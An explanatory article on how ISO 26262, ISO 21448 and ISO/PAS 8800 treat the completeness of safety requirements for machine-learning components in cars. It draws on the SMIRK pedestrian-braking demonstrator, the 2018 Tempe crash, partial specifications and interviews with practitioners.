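# Completeness of safety requirements for machine-learning components in automotive standards

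## Which standards set safety requirements for machine learning in cars?

A safety requirement states what a part of a vehicle must do, or must never do, to avoid putting people at unreasonable risk. Car makers have long written such requirements for brakes, steering and other electronics. They now also have to write them for machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers need a complete set of safety requirements for an ML component before it goes into a function that can hurt someone. They use that set to choose training data, design tests and argue that the car is safe, so a requirement left out of the set can go unnoticed at every step.

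Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, guide safety requirements for machine learning in cars. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no fault but can't handle the situation it is in. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence. A company that builds emergency braking around a pedestrian-detecting network needs all three.

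*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the requirements and safety case for such a system, which serves as a running example here. SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image and decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules catch absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the result passes both checks, the car brakes at full power, though the driver remains in charge throughout.

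### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the three, with a first edition in 2011 and a second in 2018. It adapts IEC 61508, a more general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction may be a random hardware failure, such as a flipped bit in memory, or a systematic failure, such as a programming error present in every car of the series.

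The work starts with what ISO calls the concept phase, in which engineers define the item (the vehicle function under study and its boundaries) and then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Hazards are defined for the whole vehicle, so a wrong output from the network matters only through what the car then does. At a workshop on SMIRK, Borg and colleagues identified two categories of hazard. The car might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake when no pedestrian is there, which is called ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian very high in severity but high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking slightly lower in severity, though it can still kill, and very low in controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

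ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, controllability, and exposure, which is roughly how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could do damage. Together, these ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). A class below A, called QM for quality management, is not an ASIL. The level determines which of the standard's requirements and safety measures apply, so a D hazard requires far more development effort than an A hazard.

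A study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, shows that a hazard's rating can depend on whether the driver is engaged. Its analysts applied the concept phase to a generic lane-centering system and found five vehicle-level hazards, such as leaving the lane because the system steers too little. They rated the hazards from ASIL B to ASIL D where the design keeps the driver engaged, but rated all five ASIL D where the driver might not be paying attention and at all higher levels of automation. They assumed the same basic system architecture throughout.

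Each hazard then leads to a safety goal, a safety requirement on the whole vehicle that inherits the hazard's ASIL. A goal that covers several hazards takes the strictest level among them. Engineers break the goals down into requirements on parts. SMIRK's top-level requirement is that the car shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the ML component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision of less than four seconds (the "if" half), and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data (the "only if" half).

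The lane-centering analysts used two methods of hazard analysis, one of which identified five hazards and the other six. After discussion, they merged the sixth, in which neither the driver nor the car controls the steering, into an existing hazard about handing over control. From the resulting five hazards, they derived 47 functional safety requirements, plus 26 additional ones. ISO 26262 does not prescribe a particular method of hazard analysis, so a team's requirements depend partly on the method it chooses and on its analysts' judgement.

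Engineers usually draw the development process as a V, and ISO uses this V-model as its reference for product development. Down the left side, they refine vehicle-level goals into requirements on systems, then on hardware and software, then on individual units. At the bottom they build the units. Up the right side they test the units, assemble them and test again, checking each level against the requirements at the same level on the left. For software, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists software safety requirements, unit verification and integration testing among the evidence that ISO 26262 calls for. If a requirement is missing on the left, there is no matching test on the right, so the product can pass every test despite the omission.

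### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448

The NHTSA study excluded perception failures, poor lighting and other sensing errors that don't come from malfunctioning electronics. This follows from the scope of ISO 26262, under which engineers assume the intended function is safe and look for deviations from it. For a pedestrian detector, this leaves out most of what people worry about, such as the network missing a child in a dark coat when the camera is working and the software is running as written.

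According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), this gap became apparent during the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, and a separate working group addressed it. ISO published the result as a preliminary document in 2019 and as a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022. The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

The central term is functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) divides into two forms. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier's low accuracy. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Either form causes harm only when something in the driving scene activates it, which ISO calls the triggering condition. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign on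 a highway as a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the misidentification, and the functional insufficiency is the weak perception.

For a missed pedestrian, the chain might start with low sun behind the pedestrian (the triggering condition) and a network that performs poorly on backlit images (the performance insufficiency). The network fails to detect the pedestrian, which ISO would call an output insufficiency because it arises in one element of the system. If no other element compensates, the car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour at vehicle level. Harm follows if the driver also fails to brake in time.

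SMIRK also provides a possible example of the other form. Its requirements cover only upright pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues state that the system is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. A network could satisfy all of these requirements and still fail to detect someone who has fallen. ISO's term for this is a *potential* insufficiency of specification until an analysis establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, but it is hard to see how a real emergency-braking product could leave that question unresolved.

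ISO notes that this definition also covers gaps in derived requirements, including requirements that an organisation keeps in a database and does not call "the specification". An incomplete set of requirements on a pedestrian-detecting network can therefore itself be a functional insufficiency, and a possible cause of harm that the SOTIF work has to look for.

One could object that a gap in the requirements is just another systematic fault, which would put it back under ISO 26262. ISO concedes that this reading is possible. It keeps the two apart because the countermeasures differ, and it describes the standards as complementary. Its overview of which document covers which cause of harm looks in part like this, with examples from pedestrian braking added:

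| Cause | Example | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in electronics or software | A memory error corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including that of an AI algorithm | The network misses a backlit pedestrian | ISO 21448 |
| Foreseeable misuse | The driver stops watching the road and relies on the system | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attack on a security weakness | An intruder alters the image on its way to the network | ISO/SAE 21434 |

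In the SOTIF process set out in ISO 21448, engineers specify the function, look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the function or restrict its use, then repeat the analysis. Once they judge the risk acceptable, they test the system in known hazardous scenarios and then search for unknown ones. In the last step, as Borg and colleagues describe it, the developers estimate how likely the car is to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour, and accept the system if the remaining risk is small enough. The process therefore does not depend on foreseeing every situation.

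### Learned parts: ISO/PAS 8800

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives much specific guidance on how to develop a neural network. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to provide it. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the document "tailors or extends" the other two. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and builds on the concepts of ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for those systems, and guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in operation. These activities form an AI safety lifecycle, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes as an iterative process based on the V-model.

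Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain which parts of a vehicle function fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and which fall under ISO 26262. An AI system is an element that contains one or more AI components. Some are AI models, such as a trained network, and others prepare the input or process the output. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and any component that isn't an AI model, even one inside the AI system. In SMIRK, ISO/PAS 8800 would therefore cover the two neural networks, and ISO 26262 would cover the hand-written rules that check their output, the radar software and the brake controller.

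The function determines which documents apply. ISO 21448 covers functions where safety depends on awareness of the situation, gained through complex sensors and algorithms. According to ISO, for example, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. Skoglund and colleagues studied a similar case, a network that estimates the charge left in a car battery, and needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

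ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to the safety work on the encompassing system, the larger vehicle system that contains the AI system. That work produces allocated safety requirements, which the AI team refines into AI safety requirements for its own system. If the AI system can't meet a requirement, or the team can't find adequate data to show that it does, the team refers the problem back to the encompassing system level. Skoglund and colleagues mention restricting the operating conditions and adding a different kind of sensor as possible solutions.

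This division of labour depends heavily on the hand-over. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and other measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions while a person stands by to take over. Even the much simpler SMIRK gives the objection some support. Its 93% accuracy target came from a worked example in a guidance document, not from a tolerable rate of accidents. Borg and colleagues then checked by experiment that the target suited their system, which is reasonable for a demonstrator.

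ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for what makes an AI system safe enough. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for such requirements. Each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI system is acceptably safe.

### Status and revision

"PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can publish sooner than a full International Standard. Like ISO's other standards, the document is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. One clause sets out the conditions under which a company can claim conformity with it. The document is 172 pages long, and ISO sells it for 227 Swiss francs.

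On 10 February 2026 ISO marked the document as due for revision. It also dropped an earlier plan to split the document into two new specifications, and is now preparing a series of full International Standards to replace it. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered the first two parts of the series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as projects. ISO 8800-1 will cover definitions and concepts. ISO 8800-2 will cover general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, independent of any particular AI technology, and ISO intends later parts to refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early stage, well before a draft goes out for public comment. ISO 21448 also began as a preliminary document, and the full standard followed three years later.

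Two supporting reports are also under way. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as TR 25016, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and gives 2 June 2026 as the start date for both. ISO 26262 is also being revised. ISO sent out a draft of Part 8, which includes the rules for managing safety requirements, for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so it will not have the result before January 2027. Until the new texts appear, engineers who write requirements for an ML component work from the 2018, 2022 and 2024 editions.

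## What does it mean for a set of safety requirements to be complete?

Engineers who call a set of safety requirements complete may mean that each level of requirements fully implements the level above it (complete refinement), that the requirements address every hazard and cause the team knows about (hazard coverage), or that they address every situation the car can meet on the road (situation coverage). A reviewer can check refinement by comparing the documents for the two levels, and hazard coverage by comparing the requirements with the list of known hazards and causes. Situation coverage can't be checked this way because nobody has a list of every situation the car can meet.

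Published definitions differ in which of these meanings they use. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) equates completeness with full coverage of the safety goals, while *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) extends it to all applicable safety issues, up to and including disposal. According to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), completeness only makes sense relative to something, such as the results of an earlier hazard analysis. If so, a statement that a set is complete means little unless it specifies what the set is complete relative to.

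### The criteria in ISO 26262

Clause 6 of ISO 26262-8:2018 sets the rules for specifying and managing safety requirements. ISO sells the text, and its free preview shows only the clause's headings, so most of what the public can read about the clause comes from documents that cite it. One is the *Specification of Safety Extensions* (2021), a now obsolete document from AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software. It gives clause numbers for the labels and links that each safety requirement needs. The table adds the main criteria for sets of requirements and applies them all to SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator.

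| Applies to | Property | In pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| Each requirement | Recognisable as a safety requirement | "Identify pedestrians" carries a safety label |
| Each requirement | Allocated to an element | It belongs to the pedestrian-detecting network |
| Each requirement | Permanent identifier, status and ASIL | Engineers can find it, see whether it is approved and know how strict to be |
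| The set | Hierarchy, with links to the level above | It links up to "brake if and only if a collision is imminent" |
| The set | Completeness | The lower requirements together deliver that braking requirement |
| The set | External consistency | No other requirement gives a threshold that conflicts with four seconds |
| The set | No duplication within a level | The four-second threshold appears once, so nobody can update one copy and forget another |

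Researchers who cite the standard quote its completeness criterion, which requires each level to "fully implement all safety requirements of the previous level". This criterion covers only how completely each level refines the one above it. Safety goals are at the top of the hierarchy and have no previous level, so a set of requirements can meet the criterion even if a safety goal is missing.

ISO 26262 relies on hazard analysis to find safety goals. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues) calls a complete set of these goals key to the safety of automated driving. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the safety case has to trace the software back to the hazards and argue that the hazards and requirements are "adequately complete". The word "adequately" implies that completeness is a matter of judgement.

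Individual requirements can also be complete or incomplete, though a set of complete requirements can still be missing one. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a test of how well language models assess requirements, defines a requirement as complete if it describes enough to meet the need or higher-level requirement behind it. "The network shall identify pedestrians" is incomplete because it omits when the network must do so. SMIRK's version adds the condition that the time to collision is under four seconds. *ImReq* (2026), which works from the general requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, lists completeness among six qualities that a reader can judge from the statement alone. But the statement alone only reveals gaps in the wording, such as a missing condition or unit. To judge whether four seconds is enough, the reader also needs the parent requirement and some facts about braking.

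### What a reviewer can check on paper

Some gaps in a set of requirements can be found without any knowledge of cars. *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, illustrates two of them with a thermostat. One requirement turns the display indicator white while the heating is off. If no requirement defines what the indicator does in the other heating modes, the set has an input gap. If the indicator can also show other colours but no requirement ever sets them, the set has an output gap. The project also looks for conflicts between requirements. If a second requirement turned the indicator blue during set-up, a thermostat with the heating off and set-up running would have to show both colours.

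SMIRK's braking logic would pass such a check. It depends on four yes-or-no conditions: the time to collision is under four seconds, the first network detects a pedestrian, the second network accepts the detection, and the hand-written rules accept it too. The car brakes in one of the 16 possible combinations and not in the other 15, so no case is undefined. But the check treats the first network's detection as an input, so the logic would pass even if that network never detected anyone.

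Refinement is harder to check, because a reviewer has to decide whether the lower requirements are enough. In an example from AUTOSAR, the parent requirement is that a control unit receives a certain message correctly. AUTOSAR splits this into two requirements. One part of the software must convert the message correctly, and the control unit must detect communication faults that could violate the safety goal. A further requirement makes the conversion and the fault detection independent of each other. If someone deleted the independence requirement, the other two would still link to their parent, but a single fault could corrupt the message and disable the check on it.

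A link records that an engineer thought two requirements were related. A tool that follows links can find a parent requirement with no children, but it can't check whether the children are sufficient, meaning that together they logically imply the parent. Software can sometimes prove this if engineers write every requirement in a formal language. Most requirements are in ordinary prose, so a reviewer has to judge whether the children are sufficient.

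Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, reach a similar view of system models, which are formal or semi-formal descriptions of a system and its requirements. Such models help a great deal with consistency, but they can't ensure that the model itself is complete. The standards also differ in how much tracing they demand. According to Nolte and Maurer, ISO 26262 makes it mandatory to trace hardware and software safety requirements to the design, whereas ISO 21448 only calls traceability "desirable". (ISO/PAS 8800 has a tracing rule of its own for AI systems.)

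Automated driving makes completeness harder to judge. *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* attributes this to a growing "semantic gap" between levels of requirements, since nobody fully specifies what the electronics have to do. There is a wide gap, for example, between "drive safely past the school" and a requirement on a camera. The paper recommends more refinement steps, so that each covers a smaller gap, and says ISO 26262 should prescribe them. This should make each step easier to review, but more steps also mean more chances to miss something.

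### Assumptions about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account of how requirements depend on facts about the world in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They separate three kinds of statement. A requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world, such as that cars don't hit pedestrians. A specification S describes what the machine does with the signals it can read and set. Domain assumptions describe what is true of the world whatever the machine does. Zave and Jackson labelled these K, for knowledge, but later work often uses W, for world. The condition is

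W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. S alone is almost never enough, because a specification about radar signals and brake commands doesn't mention pedestrians getting hurt.

A simplified version of pedestrian braking shows how this works. The figures for speed, delay and grip are illustrative and don't come from SMIRK.

- R: the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its path.
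- W: the radar can see the pedestrian when the car is four seconds away, the pedestrian is upright, and the road has enough grip for the car to slow down at 5 m/s².
- S: when the time to collision falls to four seconds and the camera image shows an upright pedestrian, the system applies full braking within half a second.

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car four seconds away is 55.6 metres from the pedestrian. It travels up to 6.9 metres before the brakes act, and braking takes another 19.3 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). The car therefore stops within 26.2 metres, more than 29 metres short of the pedestrian. R follows from W and S, so S is complete by this test.

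Suppose there is ice on the road and the car can only slow down at 1 m/s². It needs 96 metres to stop and has 48.6 left when the brakes act, so it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. Or suppose the pedestrian has fallen over. S then does not require braking, and unless the driver steps in, the car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. In both cases the system satisfies S, so testing it against S would find no fault. Checking the derivation would find none either, because a valid derivation can start from a false assumption.

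Zave and Jackson anticipated this. For requirements work to be finished, they require the derivation, but also that someone confirm each domain assumption is true and that the customer accept the requirements. They also require a proof that W and S don't contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Confirming that W is true is informal, however, because no proof can establish an assumption about the world, such as that pedestrians stay on their feet.

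Once engineers discover a false assumption, they can change S, for example by requiring the network to recognise people lying down. They can also restrict the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function is designed to work. If the ODD excludes icy roads, the assumption about grip holds within it. That only helps if the car or the driver detects the ice and acts on it, which is a new requirement or a new assumption.

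### Known hazards and unknown scenarios

A reviewer can check part of hazard coverage from the documents by taking each listed hazard, finding its safety goal and tracing the requirements that follow from it. For SMIRK, that means starting from two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking. But the reviewer can't tell from the list whether any hazards are missing. In NHTSA's lane-centering study, the two methods produced different numbers of hazards.

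Situation coverage has no agreed list to start from. A team could try to make one by describing each driving scene with, say, 20 attributes (such as weather, road type and what a pedestrian is wearing) and five values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Engineers can group and sample these, so the number alone might not rule out the approach. The more basic problem is that the list may omit an attribute nobody thought of. A team could test all 95 trillion combinations and still miss a hazard that depends on that attribute.

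In ISO 21448, ISO accepts that descriptions of the road will be incomplete. According to one note, use cases typically don't list every relevant scenario. According to another, a scene containing everything present can only be modelled in simulation. The standard addresses these gaps in two ways.

It treats a gap in the specification as an insufficiency of specification, which may be known or unknown at any point in the system's life. In one of ISO's examples, a system can't handle an uncommon road sign because the sign isn't in the specification. In another, an incomplete specification of the following distance leads adaptive cruise control to drive too close to the vehicle ahead. The road-sign system may satisfy its specification, just as the braking system in the example above satisfied S.

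ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. The development team tries to shrink the two hazardous areas. Clause 10 covers the evaluation of known scenarios and clause 11 that of unknown ones. The team can't put unknown scenarios into a test plan as it can known ones, so it compares its estimate of the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. A validation target for that criterion might be an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the operation phase, so that problems first seen on the road can lead to changes.

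A team can know about an insufficiency without knowing every scenario that triggers it. For example, it may know that its network is weak on backlit images and require the car to slow down when the sun is low, but not know that headlights reflected off a wet road cause the same failure. The weakness would then be listed without one of its triggering conditions, and a reviewer could easily mark the hazard as covered.

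"Unknown" here also means unknown to the people doing the work, so a specification may lack a scenario that almost anyone could have named.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental automated driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report in November 2019.

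The sensors picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, earlier than the four seconds in the braking example. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement to predict where she was going. It did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to limit the effect of false alarms, so the warning to the operator came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

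The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned likely goals to the road users it recognised, but the goals for pedestrians did not include crossing the road outside a crosswalk. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the design relied on an assumption in W that people cross at crosswalks. A refinement check could not have exposed this assumption, because the missing requirement had no lower-level requirements to inspect.

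This scenario was foreseeable. Jaywalking is common, and signs in the median near the crash site directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. A fairly ordinary list of pedestrian behaviors would have included it, so the omission is better described as a failure of hazard coverage. Tempe is therefore weak evidence for the view that safety requirements cannot be complete because road situations vary endlessly.

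One possible reason for such an omission is that automotive development has mostly focused on customers' needs. Nolte and Maurer point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 place little emphasis on stakeholders' needs, and argue that this becomes a problem once automation affects the general public. Pedestrians, for example, are not customers and have no opportunity to read the vehicle's manual.

The crash had causes besides the missing requirement. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber's system relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, and Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The design therefore also depended on the assumption that the operator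 would be attentive. If she had been, she might have made up for the false assumption about crosswalks.

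## Why is a learned component hard to specify completely?

The requirement that Uber's system lacked, to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, can be written in one sentence. Describing what a person looks like to a camera is much harder. Engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians largely because they can't write the rules themselves, so an ML component usually lacks the detailed specification that a safety engineer would check it against.

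### Examples in place of a specification

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, compared the standard's first edition with how engineers build ML components. Drawing on a 2012 paper by Spanfelner and colleagues, they pointed out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers have fully specified each component's behaviour and can verify each refinement against its specification.

For an ML component, a training set takes the place of the detailed specification. It gives the correct output for a finite list of inputs, but not for any input outside that list. It may also contain too few dangerous cases, since these tend to be rare. Checking the component against its training set is a weak test, because training adjusts the component to agree with those examples.

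Salay and colleagues ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A natural attempt is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but this leaves out a wheelchair user, someone with one arm, and anyone whose head is behind a parked van. Each revision of the rule invites another exception. They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that examples are needed to capture the rest. They suggest that functions like pedestrian recognition may be impossible to specify completely, even in principle. The evidence explains why attempts to write a complete rule keep failing, though it doesn't prove that no such rule exists.

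In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262's software process depends on a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers can understand the implementation but have no specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the network, 97% of the testing methods apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

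The 2017 paper does not rule out complete high-level requirements. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but engineers can trace it to a hazard, and requirements at that level can cover every hazard. But engineers must then show that the more detailed requirements fully implement "identify pedestrians", and they cannot do this for a machine-learning component.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that machine learning is blamed too much for incomplete specifications. In their example, an automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. If the specification doesn't mention hidden areas that may contain people, the car may be going too fast to stop, whether its software is learned or hand-written. They attribute this problem to the open world the car drives in, but accept that neural networks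 bring extra problems, such as large changes in output after small changes in input.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different requirements. A team could specify perfectly how to drive past parked cars and still have no definition of a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 appears to allow for the second problem. In a passage quoted by Nolte and colleagues, it defines an AI model as producing its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

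In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) extended the 2017 argument to verification, arguing that if engineers can't fully specify perception, they can't fully verify it either. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) still describes both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as presupposing exhaustive requirements, although ISO 21448 allows for gaps in the specification.

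### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software part of ISO 26262 and proposed changes for machine learning. They start with a decision gate, where developers assess whether a safety requirement needs an ML component. Developers must use ordinary programming if it can meet the requirement acceptably. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" needs machine learning, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" may not, because radar or lidar with conventional signal processing can do it. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement can sometimes safely replace the first.

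As they note, the substitute fails if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is the pedestrian. It would also work poorly in SMIRK, where braking for every object the radar detects would miss fewer pedestrians but cause more ghost braking.

Where machine learning is necessary, their main change is to requirement 6.4.1. The original makes engineers write software safety requirements for every software function whose failure could violate a safety requirement at the level above. The adapted version keeps this and divides the software safety requirements into two parts:

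- the "strongest partial behavioural specification" of each software safety requirement;
- a specification of the data set for training, validation and testing.

They also add a check to requirement 6.4.8 that the two parts together adequately cover the software's possible inputs, as a substitute for the completeness that engineers can't achieve.

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial one allows at least one and may allow several, so it narrows down the behaviour without settling it. These are the main forms, with examples based on theirs:

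| Form | Example | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is under 8 feet tall | A lamp post classified as a pedestrian |
| Sufficient condition | A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian | A missed pedestrian in plain view |
| Invariant | Adding snow to the image does not change the answer | A network that fails in snow |
| Probabilistic constraint | The heights of detected pedestrians follow a known distribution | A skewed data set, though not a single wrong answer |
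| Constraint from context | A figure in a shop window does not count as a pedestrian | A mannequin |

An invariant can be written as F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where F is the network's function and g is a change to the image. This constraint covers every image, not only those in a training set. Engineers can use such constraints to generate training images, verify the trained network, or check its output on the road. SMIRK's hand-written rule against pedestrians in mid-air is a necessary condition of this kind.

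Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the conditions hold with high likelihood. The 2017 paper used a height limit of 9 feet, and the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches. The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian by legs and a head, but nobody can fully specify what those look like either, which Salay and Czarnecki call a "grounding" problem. They suggest, as one remedy, a wire-frame model of the body that software can compare with the image, though engineers still have to train part of the model from examples.

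Another weakness is that a network that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies both the height condition and every invariant, because it never classifies anything over 8 feet as a pedestrian and its answer never changes. Of the conditions on single images, only the sufficient condition rules it out, and that condition has the grounding problem. The partial specification therefore needs the data set specification, and a required accuracy on that data, to rule out a useless network.

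### Human performance as the standard

People recognise pedestrians without a written definition, so another approach is to measure what people can do and require the network to match it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to cars in photographs. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

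The researchers tested eight image changes, including frost, blur, noise and brightness, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each image. To compare the changes on one scale, the researchers calculated how much visual information each altered image had lost, from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (everything lost). They then looked for the point at which people began to do significantly worse.

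People's accuracy held up to a frost level of 0.84, so the network must be at least as accurate on images frosted up to that level as on the originals. A second requirement is that the network must give the same answers before and after the change as consistently as it does for barely altered images. For frost, this applies up to a level of 0.91. This second requirement can be tested on unlabelled images. A computer can check both requirements, unlike "the network shall cope with frost".

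None of the 13 networks the researchers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failed narrowly. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added noise, but the uncertainty in that estimate (a standard deviation of 0.61 points) was larger than the loss, so the test did not show whether the network was good enough. The results were clearer for other networks, including one trained on small, low-resolution images that lost 8 points when the researchers altered the contrast.

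These requirements are only part of a specification. They compare a network's performance on altered images with its own performance on the originals, so a consistently poor network can pass. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a network with 33% accuracy on both the original and the altered images satisfies the accuracy requirement. The thresholds also depend on the images used, and the frost limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for the low-resolution set. The eight changes only degrade the picture, and none of them puts the object behind a van or into an unusual posture.

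*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 changes, 16 categories of object and 7,718 participants. No network tested matched people over the full range from slight to total distortion, and the gap was larger than earlier benchmarks had shown. Those networks date from early 2024 or before, so newer ones may do better. The method would still work for setting requirements, but matching people may not be enough. Drivers miss pedestrians in dark clothes at night, and a human standard does not require the network to see them.

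### What practitioners do instead

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies about how they write requirements for perception. They held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, then coded the transcripts by theme. They recruited participants through their own contacts and open calls to the Swedish automotive industry, so the sample is not random.

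The most common theme was breaking requirements down into smaller ones, which 90% of the participants discussed. Participants also discussed how to write specifications (68%), the operational design domain (63%), scenarios and rare cases (58%), and traceability (37%). These figures count everyone who discussed a topic, whether or not they agreed about it. Some described a conventional breakdown, starting from a goal such as no more than one collision in a billion hours. One participant thought it "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements" by the classical V-model approach.

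That participant's team would start with a rough set of requirements and find the rest through road testing. Others derived requirements from scenarios they had recorded or simulated. Several found it feasible to derive a rough accuracy figure from a vehicle function, but much harder to derive requirements on data and annotation (the labels people add to images) from that figure. One asked how anyone could tell whether a data set covered child pedestrians. Counting the children isn't enough, because they also need to be varied, and there was no agreed way to divide up the possibilities.

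Even a clear and precise specification could be useless. Participants described clients who asked for a particular accuracy and then supplied data that made it impossible to achieve, although the requirement may have looked complete.

Researchers have continued to interview practitioners about the subject. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) draws on fourteen interviews at six companies about annotation requirements, and *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on sixteen interviews at thirteen organisations, held between March and June 2025. The standards have also moved towards what the practitioners described. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements partly from functional insufficiencies discovered in operation, so some requirements will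 be written only after the cars are on the road.

### End-to-end driving

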